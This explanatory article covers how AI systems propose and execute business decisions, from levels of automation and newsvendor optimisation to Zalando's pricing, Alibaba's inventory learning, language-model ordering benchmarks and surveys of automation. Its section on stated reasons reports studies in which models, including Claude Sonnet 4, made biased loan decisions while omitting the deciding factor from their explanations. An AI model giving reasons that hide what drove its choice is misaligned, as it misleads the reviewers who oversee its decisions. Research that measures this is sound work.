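# AI Decision Proposals in Business and Their Execution Without Human Intervention

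## What is an AI decision proposal, and what is automated execution?

Companies make many decisions repeatedly, such as how much stock to order, what price to charge, whether to grant a loan, and whether to pay an insurance claim. An AI decision proposal is a specific action that an AI system recommends in such a case, for example "order 95 units". A forecast, such as "customers will probably buy 110 units next week", is different because someone still has to work out what to do about it. Automated execution means that the system also carries out the proposed action, with no person approving that particular case. A firm can have one without the other. For example, it can have a clerk confirm every proposal from an excellent AI system, or let a crude rule send out orders unattended.

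These systems range from statistical and optimisation software to AI agents, which use a language model to plan and take a series of actions through software tools.

### The parts of a decision

A shop might reorder oat milk from a wholesaler every Monday. Somebody first has to frame the problem as one order a week from this supplier, with the aim of making money on the product rather than keeping the shelf looking full. Next comes a prediction that the shop will sell 110 cartons over the coming week. Then somebody has to weigh the outcomes. An empty shelf loses sales and annoys regular customers, while leftover cartons expire. The owner decides that a reserve of 25 cartons strikes the right balance. Choosing the order size is then arithmetic. With 40 cartons in stock, the shop needs 110 + 25 − 40 = 95 more. Acting means sending the purchase order, which commits the shop's money. Learning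 comes last, when the shop compares the week's sales and waste with what it expected and corrects the forecast or the reserve.

Software can take over some of these parts and leave the rest to people. In a decision proposal, the software goes as far as choosing an option, and in automated execution it also carries that option out.

The economist Herbert Simon offered an older and coarser division into three phases in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). "Intelligence", in the military sense, is the search for situations that need a decision, "design" is the development of possible courses of action, and "choice" is the selection of one of them. Simon warned that the phases nest inside one another, since designing a solution can raise a new problem with its own three phases.

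Simon also distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions, which he meant as two ends of a continuum. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and people have worked out a definite procedure for it, so that they don't have to treat each case afresh. It is non-programmed to the extent that it is "novel, unstructured and consequential". A decision can therefore become more programmed as people develop a procedure for it.

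Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, adopted Simon's scheme but renamed its two extremes "structured" and "unstructured", because these words suggested less dependence on the computer. They called a problem fully structured when a firm can write down rules for all three phases. In their example, inventory, stock falling below a reorder point reveals the problem, a formula gives the quantity, and the computer picks the answer. They counted inventory as structured only if demand is known with high accuracy, deliveries are predictable and costs are reasonably clear. Few shops meet all three conditions, so even the oat milk order needs a forecast and a reserve.

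Their framework also helps explain why automation began at the lower levels of the organisation. It uses management scholar Robert Anthony's distinction between strategic planning, which sets a firm's goals, and operational control, which ensures that specific tasks get done. Operational control suits a computer program much better because it relies on very frequent use of detailed, accurate data from inside the firm, while strategic planning uses broader, rougher information at irregular intervals, much of it from outside.

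### From decision support to AI agents

The first business systems of this type left the decision to a manager. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* dates them to the late 1960s, when researchers built systems around a mathematical model of a business problem. Peter Keen and Michael Scott Morton, who published a book on the subject in 1978, defined a decision support system as one that brings computer analysis to decisions "where the manager's judgment is essential", according to Averweg's *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*. By that definition, a program that decided alone was not a decision support system. Financial planning systems and spreadsheets followed in the 1980s, then data warehouses and business intelligence reporting tools. Many executives were slow to adopt the early tools.

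Airlines had gone further by the early 1980s, when their yield management systems were making decisions about seat prices. Thomas Davenport, a business researcher, described these in CIO's *Decision Evolution* as the original automated decision systems. Other industries could build on business rules, which are if–then statements that experts write and a program applies, such as "refuse the loan if the applicant has missed two payments this year". In 2005 Davenport and Jeanne Harris argued in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* that automated decisions had finally arrived after a long delay. They saw it as new that companies embedded the software in the ordinary flow of work, so that nobody had to notice a problem or start an analysis. In Simon's terms, the program had taken over intelligence as well as choice. Davenport told Power (2007), in *Thought Leader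 Interview*, that only the word "support" in "decision support" was becoming obsolete.

IBM coined the next label, prescriptive analytics. It covers software that combines forecasts with a firm's objectives and constraints to recommend an action, whereas predictive analytics stops at the forecast. Critics have called the boundary between the two vague. It is clear enough in the shop's case, because the wholesaler can fill an order for 95 but can't act on a forecast of 110.

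AI agents are the most recent step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines them as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act in an environment. A yield management system makes one type of decision, through connections that engineers built for it. An agent with the right tools could read the wholesaler's email about a late delivery, look up the stock, compare another supplier's prices and fill in the order form. Software then handles more of the decision, including some of the framing.

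### Levels of automation

Engineers studied how to divide work between people and machines well before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales for AI agents back to it. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), mainly by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, the shop's till might count stock automatically and its software might compute the order, while the owner still telephones the wholesaler.

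The ten levels mostly concern the last two stages. For business decisions, they reduce to three arrangements, plus the lowest levels, where the computer makes no single proposal.

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person decides without a proposal |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Person decides without a proposal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person decides without a proposal |
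| 4 | Suggests one option | Approval of each case |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval of each case |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Supervision by exception |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervision by exception |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | No routine human role |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | No routine human role |
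| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No routine human role |

Approving each case is often called "human in the loop", and supervising by exception is often called "human on the loop". If nobody answers the system's message, the action does not go ahead at level 5 but does at level 6.

Critics of the scale object that it implies people lose some control with every gain in automation, when a firm may well be able to have more of both. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The levels are still a good way to find out what a vendor means by "automated".

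### One order under three arrangements

When each case needs approval, the shop's owner opens a screen on Monday morning and sees the proposed order of 95 cartons, the forecast of 110 and the stock of 40. She can accept the proposal or override it, which means replacing the system's decision with her own. For example, she types 140 because she knows the school across the road is holding a fair on Saturday. She has decision authority, the right to make the final choice when she and the system disagree. If she is ill and nobody opens the screen, no order goes out, and the 40 cartons last until about Wednesday at the expected rate of sale.

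Under supervision by exception, the system schedules the order for noon and sends the owner a list of the day's orders, with the unusual ones at the top. She can cancel or change any of them before noon. After that, she has to reach the wholesaler before the van leaves. If nobody responds to the list, 95 cartons arrive. The shop has also set a guardrail, a fixed limit on what the system may do, which bars it from ordering more than 150 cartons. The system passes any larger order to the owner for a decision, which is called an escalation. The shop should decide in advance what happens if nobody responds to an escalation, such as holding the order or repeating last week's.

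With no routine human role, the system sends the order and the wholesaler's software confirms it without notifying anyone. The order goes into a log, and the owner may see a monthly total. She can still switch the system off, change the reserve or lower the limit, but nobody sees this Monday's order in time to stop it.

Suppose a fault makes the stock count read zero when 40 cartons are on the shelf. The software makes the same mistake in all three cases and proposes 135 cartons. An attentive owner who approves each order may notice that the shelf is half full, and if she is away, no order goes out. Under supervision by exception, the order goes through unless she spots it on the list, because 135 is below the guardrail. With nobody in a routine role, the fault can persist for weeks. The shop buys 135 cartons a week and sells 110, so its stock grows by 25 cartons a week until somebody notices.

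Writers on AI agents have their own scales of autonomy, and their terms do not match. Feng and colleagues name five levels after the role of the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the fourth level, approver, the agent contacts the user only about an obstacle it cannot resolve or a risk specified beforehand. This is much closer to supervision by exception than to an owner confirming every order, which belongs near the bottom of the scale, with the operator. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scheme with one that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, in which the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent leads the work. A manager who reads that a product offers "consultant-level autonomy" therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether the person or the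 agent leads.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, a distinction that applies to every kind of system. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer requires it to consult the user before each action, while a program that can only do sums has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A firm can therefore control the two separately, limiting an agent's tools to reduce its agency and requiring approval to reduce its autonomy.

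### Why a better prediction does not settle who decides

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) explains why a firm should not necessarily hand over a decision when a machine predicts better than its staff. The paper defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, and judgement, in a narrow sense, as finding out what each outcome is worth. In the usual mathematics of choice, a decision-maker picks the action x with the highest expected value of u(x, θ), where θ is the uncertain state of the world and u is the pay-off. Prediction improves the estimated probabilities of θ. The paper assumes that somebody also has to spend time and effort discovering u, which the textbook model takes as given.

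Their example is credit card fraud, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose a system estimates a 10% chance that a transaction is fraudulent, and approving a fraud costs the bank €100. Approval then has an expected cost of €10. If refusing an honest customer costs €20 in lost business and goodwill, refusal has an expected cost of €18, so the bank should approve. If refusing an honest customer costs only €5, refusal has an expected cost of €4.50, so the bank should refuse, even though the prediction is the same. In general, the bank should refuse when the chance of fraud exceeds L/(L + F), where L is the cost of refusing an honest customer and F is the cost of approving a fraud. This threshold is about 17% in the first case and about 5% in the second, and the bank cannot determine which value of L is correct by improving its fraud detection.

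Better prediction does make the exact figures matter less in this example. A bank that knew for certain which transactions were fraudulent would need to know only that approving honest ones and refusing fraudulent ones pays better. Elsewhere, better prediction creates new work for judgement, and Agrawal and colleagues show how with a model of N possible situations, ordered from the most to the least frequent:

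V = Σ(i = 1 to k) μᵢ[vR + (1 − v)S] + λ Σ(i = k+1 to m) μᵢ[vR + (1 − v)S] + Σ(i = m+1 to N) μᵢS

Here V is the expected value of the whole arrangement, μᵢ is the probability of situation i, and S is the pay-off from a safe default action. A riskier action yields a larger pay-off, R, in a share v of situations and less than S in the others. Anyone who knows the pay-offs takes the risky action where it yields R and the default otherwise, which gives the term in square brackets. The factor λ rises with the quality of human judgement but is below one because judgement takes time.

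The three sums describe three groups of weeks in the shop. The first group is ordinary weeks and weeks before public holidays, when the owner already knows what to order and has put that knowledge into the software. In the second, the system can recognise the situation, such as a marathon passing the door, but nobody has written a rule for it, so a person has to work out what it is worth. In the third, neither the system nor the owner can tell what is coming, so the best choice is the usual order, which a machine can place as well as anyone. In the model, software therefore handles the most familiar and the most obscure cases, and people handle those in between.

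A better forecasting system raises m, the number of situations it can recognise. Before, the shop did not know a marathon was coming and placed its usual order. Now the system flags the marathon in advance, and the owner has to decide whether to change the order. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that, other things equal, better AI brings more human labour into a given task. They add that a firm can study and program those human judgements, which raises k and moves cases back to the machine. Whether people end up deciding more or less depends on whether m or k grows faster, which forecast accuracy alone does not determine.

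In the model, only people can supply judgement. That assumption was easier to accept in 2019 than it is now, because a language model can suggest what a lost customer is worth or draft an ordering rule for marathon weeks. The owner still bears the loss if the suggestion is wrong, so she has to decide whether to adopt it, and a more accurate forecast of oat milk sales will not help her make that decision.

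## How does an AI system arrive at a proposed decision?

An AI system can calculate a proposal from a forecast or learn which choices tend to work well from the results of earlier actions. A language model can assemble a proposal from documents, data and the output of other programs. Real systems often combine these methods.

### Forecasting, then optimising

The owner in the oat milk example chose her reserve of 25 cartons by judgement. For goods that don't keep, a formula can set the reserve once she knows the costs. The classic case is the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

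Suppose a shop buys a product for €6, sells it for €10 and throws away unsold units every evening. A forecasting model estimates that demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. The best order is smaller than the forecast of 100 units because a missed sale costs the shop €4 in profit, while an unsold unit costs it €6.

The shop should keep adding units to the order as long as the next one has more than a 60% chance of selling, since 60% of €10 is exactly the €6 that the unit costs. At 100 units the chance is only 50%. It is 60% at about 95 units, so the system proposes 95. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial, derives the general formula:

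Q = F⁻¹((p − c)/p)

Here Q is the order, p is the price, c is the unit cost, and F(x) is the probability that demand is x or less. The shop should aim to meet all demand with probability (p − c)/p, which is called the critical ratio. In the example it is 4/10 = 0.4, and the 40% point of this normal distribution is 100 − 0.253 × 20, or about 95.

Here the correction adds only about €3 to expected profit, which is about €323 with 95 units and €320 with 100. But if the product cost only €1, the critical ratio would be 0.9 and the best order would be 126 units. Ordering the forecast of 100 would then reduce expected profit from about €865 to €820.

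### How Zalando sets discounts

The online fashion retailer Zalando uses this forecast-then-optimise method on a large scale. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) describes its weekly system. Every product starts at full price. Later, a forecasting model predicts the product's weekly demand in each country at 15 possible discount levels. A mixed-integer optimiser, a program that can choose between separate options, then picks a discount between 0% and 70% for each product to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. The price takes effect unless a manager overrides it.

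The optimiser can't set each product's discount separately because the products share a revenue target. A deeper discount on coats may bring in enough revenue to allow a smaller one on shoes. *Tricks from the Trade for Large-Scale Markdown Pricing* (2024) explains that Zalando therefore has to optimise across whole markets, or several markets at once. To keep the calculation manageable, the software adds a penalty for missing the shared target, which splits the task back into small problems, one for each product.

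Zalando also sets guardrails against forecast errors, including a maximum discount and a maximum price change from one week to the next. If the model wrongly predicts that sales will triple at a 70% discount, which the product has never had, an optimiser without these limits will tend to select that discount.

The company built a separate system for sales events such as Black Friday, when prices change daily. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, give its objective: for each product, choose the discount d that maximises

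LTP(d) + α · NMV(d)

Net merchandise value (NMV) is roughly the revenue from the event. Long-term profit (LTP) is the profit from the event plus the future value of the remaining stock. The number α sets how much long-term profit Zalando will give up for an extra euro of revenue now. Here is an invented example with 100 coats in stock, a full price of €100 and a future value of €50 for each unsold coat, ignoring returns, tax and delivery costs.

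| Discount | Forecast sales | Revenue | Value of unsold coats | Long-term profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | €2,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| 20% | 40 | €3,200 | €3,000 | €6,200 |
| 40% | 70 | €4,200 | €1,500 | €5,700 |

With α = 0, the system proposes 20%. Moving to 40% would increase revenue by €1,000 and reduce long-term profit by €500, so the system proposes 40% when α is above 0.5. A forecast cannot supply α, so Zalando's managers choose it after seeing the predicted results for several values. This choice is the judgement that Agrawal and colleagues distinguish from prediction.

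The value of an unsold coat is an estimate. The sales system averages the weekly system's profit forecasts to get it, while *Measuring Opportunity Cost with Stock Lifetime Value* (2026) proposes forecasting it directly from signals such as the stock level and the recent rate of sale. If each unsold coat were worth only €20 later, the 40% discount would be the best option even with α = 0.

In 23 A/B tests, the new system earned about 6% more profit than Zalando's earlier mix of algorithmic and manual pricing. It also finishes in minutes instead of hours, because no revenue target links the products and it can solve each one separately.

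### When a more accurate forecast gives a worse decision

Suppose a firm has to choose between two suppliers whose true costs will be 10 and 11. One model forecasts 10.4 and 10.3. These figures are close, but their order is wrong, so the firm picks the more expensive supplier and pays 1 too much. Another model forecasts 14 and 15. Both figures are 4 too high, but the firm still picks the cheaper supplier because their order is right.

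Developers usually train a forecasting model to make its squared errors small. By that measure, the forecasts of 10.4 and 10.3 are far better, since their squared errors total 0.65, compared with 32 for the distant forecasts. Liu instead measures the decision loss, which is the true cost of the option the forecast leads to minus the true cost of the best option. This loss is 1 for the close forecasts and 0 for the distant ones. Decision-focused learning trains the model to reduce it. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) contrasts this approach with prediction-focused learning, which trains the model to forecast without regard to the decision that follows.

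Decision loss is hard to use in training, which normally adjusts a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. Lowering the forecast for the cheaper supplier from 10.4 to 10.35 is an improvement, but it doesn't change the firm's choice, so the decision loss stays at 1. The loss then drops suddenly when the forecast falls below 10.3. Researchers therefore train models on substitute losses that change more smoothly.

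Decision-focused learning can also do worse than ordinary forecasting. According to Liu, it has the advantage when the model is too simple for the data, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship. In one of the tutorial's examples, a driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions. The straight line that best fits the cost data has the driver switch roads at 4 on the scale of conditions, when the right point is about 1. A line with a worse overall fit gives the right switching point. If the model can represent the true pattern, however, ordinary training tends to learn it from less data, because judging a model only by its decisions discards much of the information in the costs.

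A model trained for one decision may also be useless for another. The forecasts of 14 and 15 would mislead the firm if it could make the part in-house for 12.

Birr and colleagues at Zalando found a related problem in a simulation. They trained two versions of the sales forecaster on different measures of error, and the two were about equally accurate. They then had the optimiser choose discounts using each version, and compared the revenue with what perfect knowledge of demand would bring. With the version trained on squared error, predicted revenue was 7% above that benchmark, but achieved revenue was 11% below it. With the other version, predicted revenue was 8% below the benchmark and achieved revenue was 9% below. An optimiser searches through many discounts, so it tends to pick those for which the sales forecast happens to be too high.

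Both versions produced almost the same long-term profit, which the optimiser was maximising. The second version was better mainly because its predictions were realistic, which matters to a manager who chooses α by comparing predicted revenue and profit.

### Learning from the results of past actions

A system can also learn which actions work without making an explicit forecast. The simplest such system is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among a few actions, receives the result of only the action it chose, and uses facts about each case to improve later choices. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.

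Suppose an online shop can offer each visitor either free delivery or a 10% discount. For each visit, the bandit records whether the visitor is new, which offer it made and the resulting profit. After several thousand visits, it estimates an average profit per new visitor of €3.20 with free delivery and €2.90 with the discount, so it proposes free delivery for new visitors. It still has to try the discount occasionally, because the estimates could be wrong and customers change.

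These trials cost money. If 100,000 new visitors come each month and the program picks an offer at random for 5% of them, about 2,500 get the worse offer. At 30 cents each, that costs €750 a month. A common refinement, Thompson sampling, picks each offer with the estimated probability that it is the best, so clearly bad offers soon become rare. For other decisions, experiments are much more expensive. A bank that wants to know whether it refuses too many people has to lend to some applicants it would normally turn down, and a single default can cost thousands of euros.

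Firms also have to consider how customers will view an experiment. Zalando randomises prices by product, so two customers looking at the same shoes see the same price. Sales events give Zalando few chances to test, and a bad price during one could be very costly.

Learning from old records would be cheaper, but they can be badly misleading about prices. Suppose a hotel charges €90 on quiet nights and fills 50 rooms, and charges €150 during trade fairs and fills 95. A program that compares the two will estimate that raising the price by €60 brings in 45 more bookings, when the same increase on any given night might lose 18. The manager raised the price because demand was high, but the program treats the high demand as an effect of the price. Similarly, fashion retailers mark down products that aren't selling, so their records make discounts look less effective than they are.

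A pricing system must predict what demand will be if the firm sets a certain price, which isn't the same as what demand has usually been at that price. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023), which describes Zalando's weekly forecaster, defines its target in this causal way but leaves a fuller causal treatment for future work. The forecaster for sales events has a rule that a higher discount can never lower predicted demand, but the size of the predicted effect can still be wrong. Zalando's researchers have also tested double machine learning, which predicts both prices and sales from everything else in the records, then measures how the unexplained part of sales moves with the unexplained part of prices. This method works only if the records include whatever managers were reacting to when they set prices.

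### Reinforcement learning for stock

Reinforcement learning deals with actions that change what the firm faces later. For example, a large order today leaves less need to order next week. Many methods estimate a quantity Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s, through the relation

Q(s, a) = E[r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and δ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. The system starts with poor estimates and improves them using the results of its actions.

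Old records are more useful for learning how much stock to order than for learning what price to set, because the size of an order usually doesn't affect how many people want the product. A program can replay last spring's demand with a different order size and work out what would have happened. It can't do this for days when the product sold out, because nobody recorded the customers who left without buying.

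Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, trains its ordering system this way. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 the system has managed orders for all the products Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. For days when a product sold out, Alibaba estimates the missing demand from the time the stock ran out. The reward combines the share of days that end without stock and the average time goods stay in the warehouse. Alibaba has to decide how much each counts, just as Zalando has to choose α.

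Standard reinforcement learning has a mixed record on such problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning matched good simple rules only after extensive tuning, and often lost to specialised methods. A single tuning trial takes Alibaba about 24 hours. To address this, the company built some inventory theory into its system. The neural network chooses a target for total stock, and the system subtracts what the company already has or expects to receive to get the order, much as in the oat milk order. In Xie and colleagues' synthetic tests, this made good settings much quicker to find. Amazon researchers took a similar approach in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025).

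Alibaba's most impressive result, a 9.5-day reduction in the time goods spent in stock, is also its least reliable. It came from a July 2024 pilot for which the company deliberately chose products with serious inventory problems, some of which would probably have improved anyway. For the wider rollout in April 2025, Alibaba compared the actual results with a simulation of its old system. Goods from abroad spent one day less in stock and goods from China two days less, and products sold out about as often as before. This gain is smaller and depends on the simulation being accurate, but it covers nearly the whole product range.

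### Proposals by language models and agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text so far. To get business proposals from it, developers connect the model to software that supplies company records and runs other programs. When the model writes a request in a set format, such as one for the current stock of oat milk, the software looks up the figure and adds it to the text, and the model continues from there.

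Suppose the wholesaler emails the shop on Monday morning to say that this week's delivery won't arrive until Friday. An agent reads the email and finds that the shop has 40 cartons in stock. It calls the forecasting program, which predicts sales of 63 cartons from Monday to Thursday, so the shop would be 23 short. The agent then compares two options. Waiting would lose 23 sales at a profit of €1 each, or €23. Another supplier can deliver on Tuesday but charges 40 cents more per carton and €5 for delivery, which adds €14.20. The agent proposes buying 23 cartons from the other supplier and writes a short case for it.

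The agent can do this only if the information is recorded where it can find it. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) list five kinds of knowledge that a company decision may draw on: what happened, what things are, what will probably happen, how to do the task, and what the rules allow. They argue that firms concentrate on records of past events and on procedures, and neglect definitions and rules. Their position paper gives two illustrative cases but doesn't measure how much this neglect matters. In the shop, if the owner has promised the wholesaler never to buy elsewhere but hasn't written this down, the agent could propose buying from another supplier.

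#### How good are the proposals?

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested language models on 1,320 simulated ordering problems. In each period, the model received the stock, past demand, its own notes from earlier periods and, in one arrangement, the order that a standard formula recommended. It returned an order and its reasons. The score is profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with no leftovers. The formula alone scored 0.445. *SabreAgent* (2026) lists the results for all three models:

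| Who sets the order | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.459 | 0.460 |
| Formula, using the model's estimates | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.458 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's proposal | 0.538 | 0.514 | 0.461 |

Letting the model revise the formula's proposal worked best on average, though it made almost no difference for GPT-5 Mini. Much of the gain came from problems in which delivery times varied and a quarter of orders never arrived. The formula cannot detect lost orders and scored 0.154 on these problems, while Gemini scored 0.385 when it could revise the formula's proposal. When deliveries were predictable, having Gemini estimate demand and the formula calculate the order worked better. When demand was stable, the formula did best on its own, because the model sometimes mistook random variation for trends.

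The models were also poor at applying the lesson of the newsvendor problem, which is to hold more stock when a missing unit costs more relative to a leftover one. As the critical ratio rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of periods that ended with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60% with the formula, as it should, but only from 74% to 76% with Gemini on its own. Gemini held about the same reserve whether a missing unit cost as much as a leftover one or 19 times as much.

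Older models had similar trouble. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) found in *Large Language Newsvendor* that GPT-4 ordered too little of high-margin products and too much of low-margin ones, as people tend to do, even when it was given the formula for the best order quantity. GPT-4o's orders were close to that quantity.

Newer models can avoid the problem by writing the formula themselves. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave models mathematical descriptions of ten types of problem, including stock control, queues and choosing which products to offer, and asked for a program to solve each type. With a single request for each type, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol wrote programs that on average matched the best published method to within 0.1%, or beat it. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released less than eight months earlier, did much worse.

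For routine decisions such as weekly orders, having a language model write a program has a practical advantage over asking it for each decision. Staff can inspect the program, and the same inputs can give the same order every week, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time. For this reason, Baek and colleagues ran one of their models 100 times on each problem in a later test, but ran the formula only once. However, the problem descriptions in their tests already included every cost and probability. A real shop has to find these out, and may describe its problem incorrectly.

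Acting on an uncertain situation remains harder. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four models on managing orders for a simulated electronics importer, with 50 runs of 26 weeks per model. Hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, appeared only as unclear signs in the weekly figures, and each week the model had to write down its assessment of the situation. All four, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, identified between 84% and 88% of the problems, usually within a week.

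Their orders were much less consistent. On a scale where 0 is the score of a simple rule that ignores all the warning signs and 1 is the score of a program that calculates the odds of every problem, the models scored from −0.23 to 0.62. The two that did worse than the simple rule ran out of stock less often than the others in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, so they seem to have paid too much to avoid shortages, for example by flying goods in at $15 a unit when sea freight cost $4. The program knew the exact probabilities and the models did not, which partly explains why no model reached 1. It doesn't explain why a model that diagnoses the situation correctly can still do worse than a rule that ignores the warning signs.

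On broad strategic questions, the models can give much the same advice whatever the company's circumstances. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked several models to choose between opposing strategies, such as competing on a distinctive product or treating it as a commodity. The models mostly favoured the fashionable side: distinctive products, long-term plans, and AI that assists staff instead of replacing them. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers compared such a model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". The advice may still be right for a particular company, but it can't be based on that company's circumstances if it hardly changes with them.

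#### Do the stated reasons explain the proposal?

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This may reassure a manager who has to approve a loan or an order. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), for the text to count as an explanation, the steps must influence the conclusion and include the factors that mattered, though not every internal computation.

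*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested whether the reasons seven models gave for hiring, loan and university admission decisions included the factors that changed those decisions. The study used pairs of applications that differed in one respect, counted how often the decision changed, and checked whether the model had given that difference as a reason. In 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

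Most effects in the hiring test were similar in size, about 3 to 5 points, and a third of all the effects had a margin of error that included zero. The models also date from 2025. Even so, an effect of 3 points would matter to a bank that decides thousands of applications, and nobody would find it by reading the explanations one at a time.

A model's written reasoning still gives some evidence of how it reached a decision. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in the reasoning of five models with bias in their answers and found correlations mostly below 0.6, so the two are related but one is a poor guide to the other. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation, but that models often keep writing long after they have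 settled on an answer. The arithmetic behind an order is therefore probably a better guide than the reasons given for rejecting a job applicant, because a model could reject the applicant without working anything out.

Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may leave out an influential factor because it had limited space, rather than because the steps it wrote are false. Either way, a reviewer at the bank can't object to a factor that the model didn't mention.

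A firm can check the reasons an AI system gives for a proposed decision without knowing how the model works internally. It can resubmit the same application with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes. If the system is an agent, the firm can also compare the agent's written justification with the log of what it looked up. For example, if the agent recommends a supplier as the cheapest but the log contains only one price request, the agent did not compare prices.

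## How many business decisions are carried out without a person today?

Nobody can say what share of business decisions software carries out alone, because statistical agencies count firms, workers and sales but not decisions. Surveys can show how many firms have automated something. The most direct survey found that about a fifth of organisations have a system that acts with little or no routine human involvement. That figure doesn't show how many decisions are automated, since a single system can make millions a day.

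### Surveys of automated decisions

451 Research, a technology research group within S&P Global, surveyed organisations about "decision optimization", the use of mathematical models and algorithms to choose actions within limits such as a budget. It found that 46% of organisations use AI for this purpose, but only 22% have a deployment that runs with minimal or no routine human involvement (Roy, 2026). Most commonly, AI informs decisions and people do the rest.

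The 22% includes any firm with at least one such deployment. A retailer that lets software reorder shampoo but leaves every other decision to people counts the same as an online lender that approves every loan by computer. The word "minimal" could also cover systems that people supervise by stepping in only for exceptions.

Roy also reports that 36% of enterprises automate financial transactions end to end, 33% do so for financial planning and analysis, and 31% for asset valuation. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 22%, because a firm that fully automates its transactions would seem to belong in that group too. The percentages may cover different sets of firms. If the 36% refers only to firms that already use AI for decision optimisation, it amounts to about 17% of all organisations. Alternatively, respondents may not count automatic payments as decision optimisation. Roy doesn't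 say which firms each percentage covers or how many responded, so the 36% is weak evidence for any estimate. Valuing an asset is also closer to a forecast than to a decision, since the valuation alone commits the firm to nothing.

Executives' trust in these systems has fallen. The share of enterprises that fully trust their own AI systems' predictions fell from a quarter in 2023 to 17% in 2026, and the share that fully trust other organisations' systems fell from 24% to 16%. Roy thinks low trust is a likely reason firms keep people involved, and attributes it largely to systems that can't explain their results. The survey did not test that explanation. A firm can reasonably automate a decision without fully trusting the system if mistakes do little harm. Respondents in 2026 may also have had different systems in mind from those in 2023, when fewer firms used language models.

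A Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in October 2026 found much less automation. It covered small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" firms, but not the largest. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported that 42% of them use AI or "algorithmic management" (software that helps managers organise work). While 61% said AI helps them take decisions, the figure for full automation was 2%. The newspaper describes this both as 2% of decisions and as 2% of companies. A share of companies seems more likely, because few managers could estimate what share of their decisions is fully automated.

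Either way, the 2% and the 22% can both be accurate. The Commission's survey focused heavily on tasks, schedules, performance and staffing, and 49% of the companies said they do not trust AI with workforce decisions. A firm might refuse to let software draw up the staff rota but still let it pay invoices.

### Official figures on AI use

Official statistics have far larger samples, but they measure only whether a firm uses AI at all. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The share using AI in any business function rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Using the Bureau's data, Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that this share averaged 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees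 over the six surveys up to early October.

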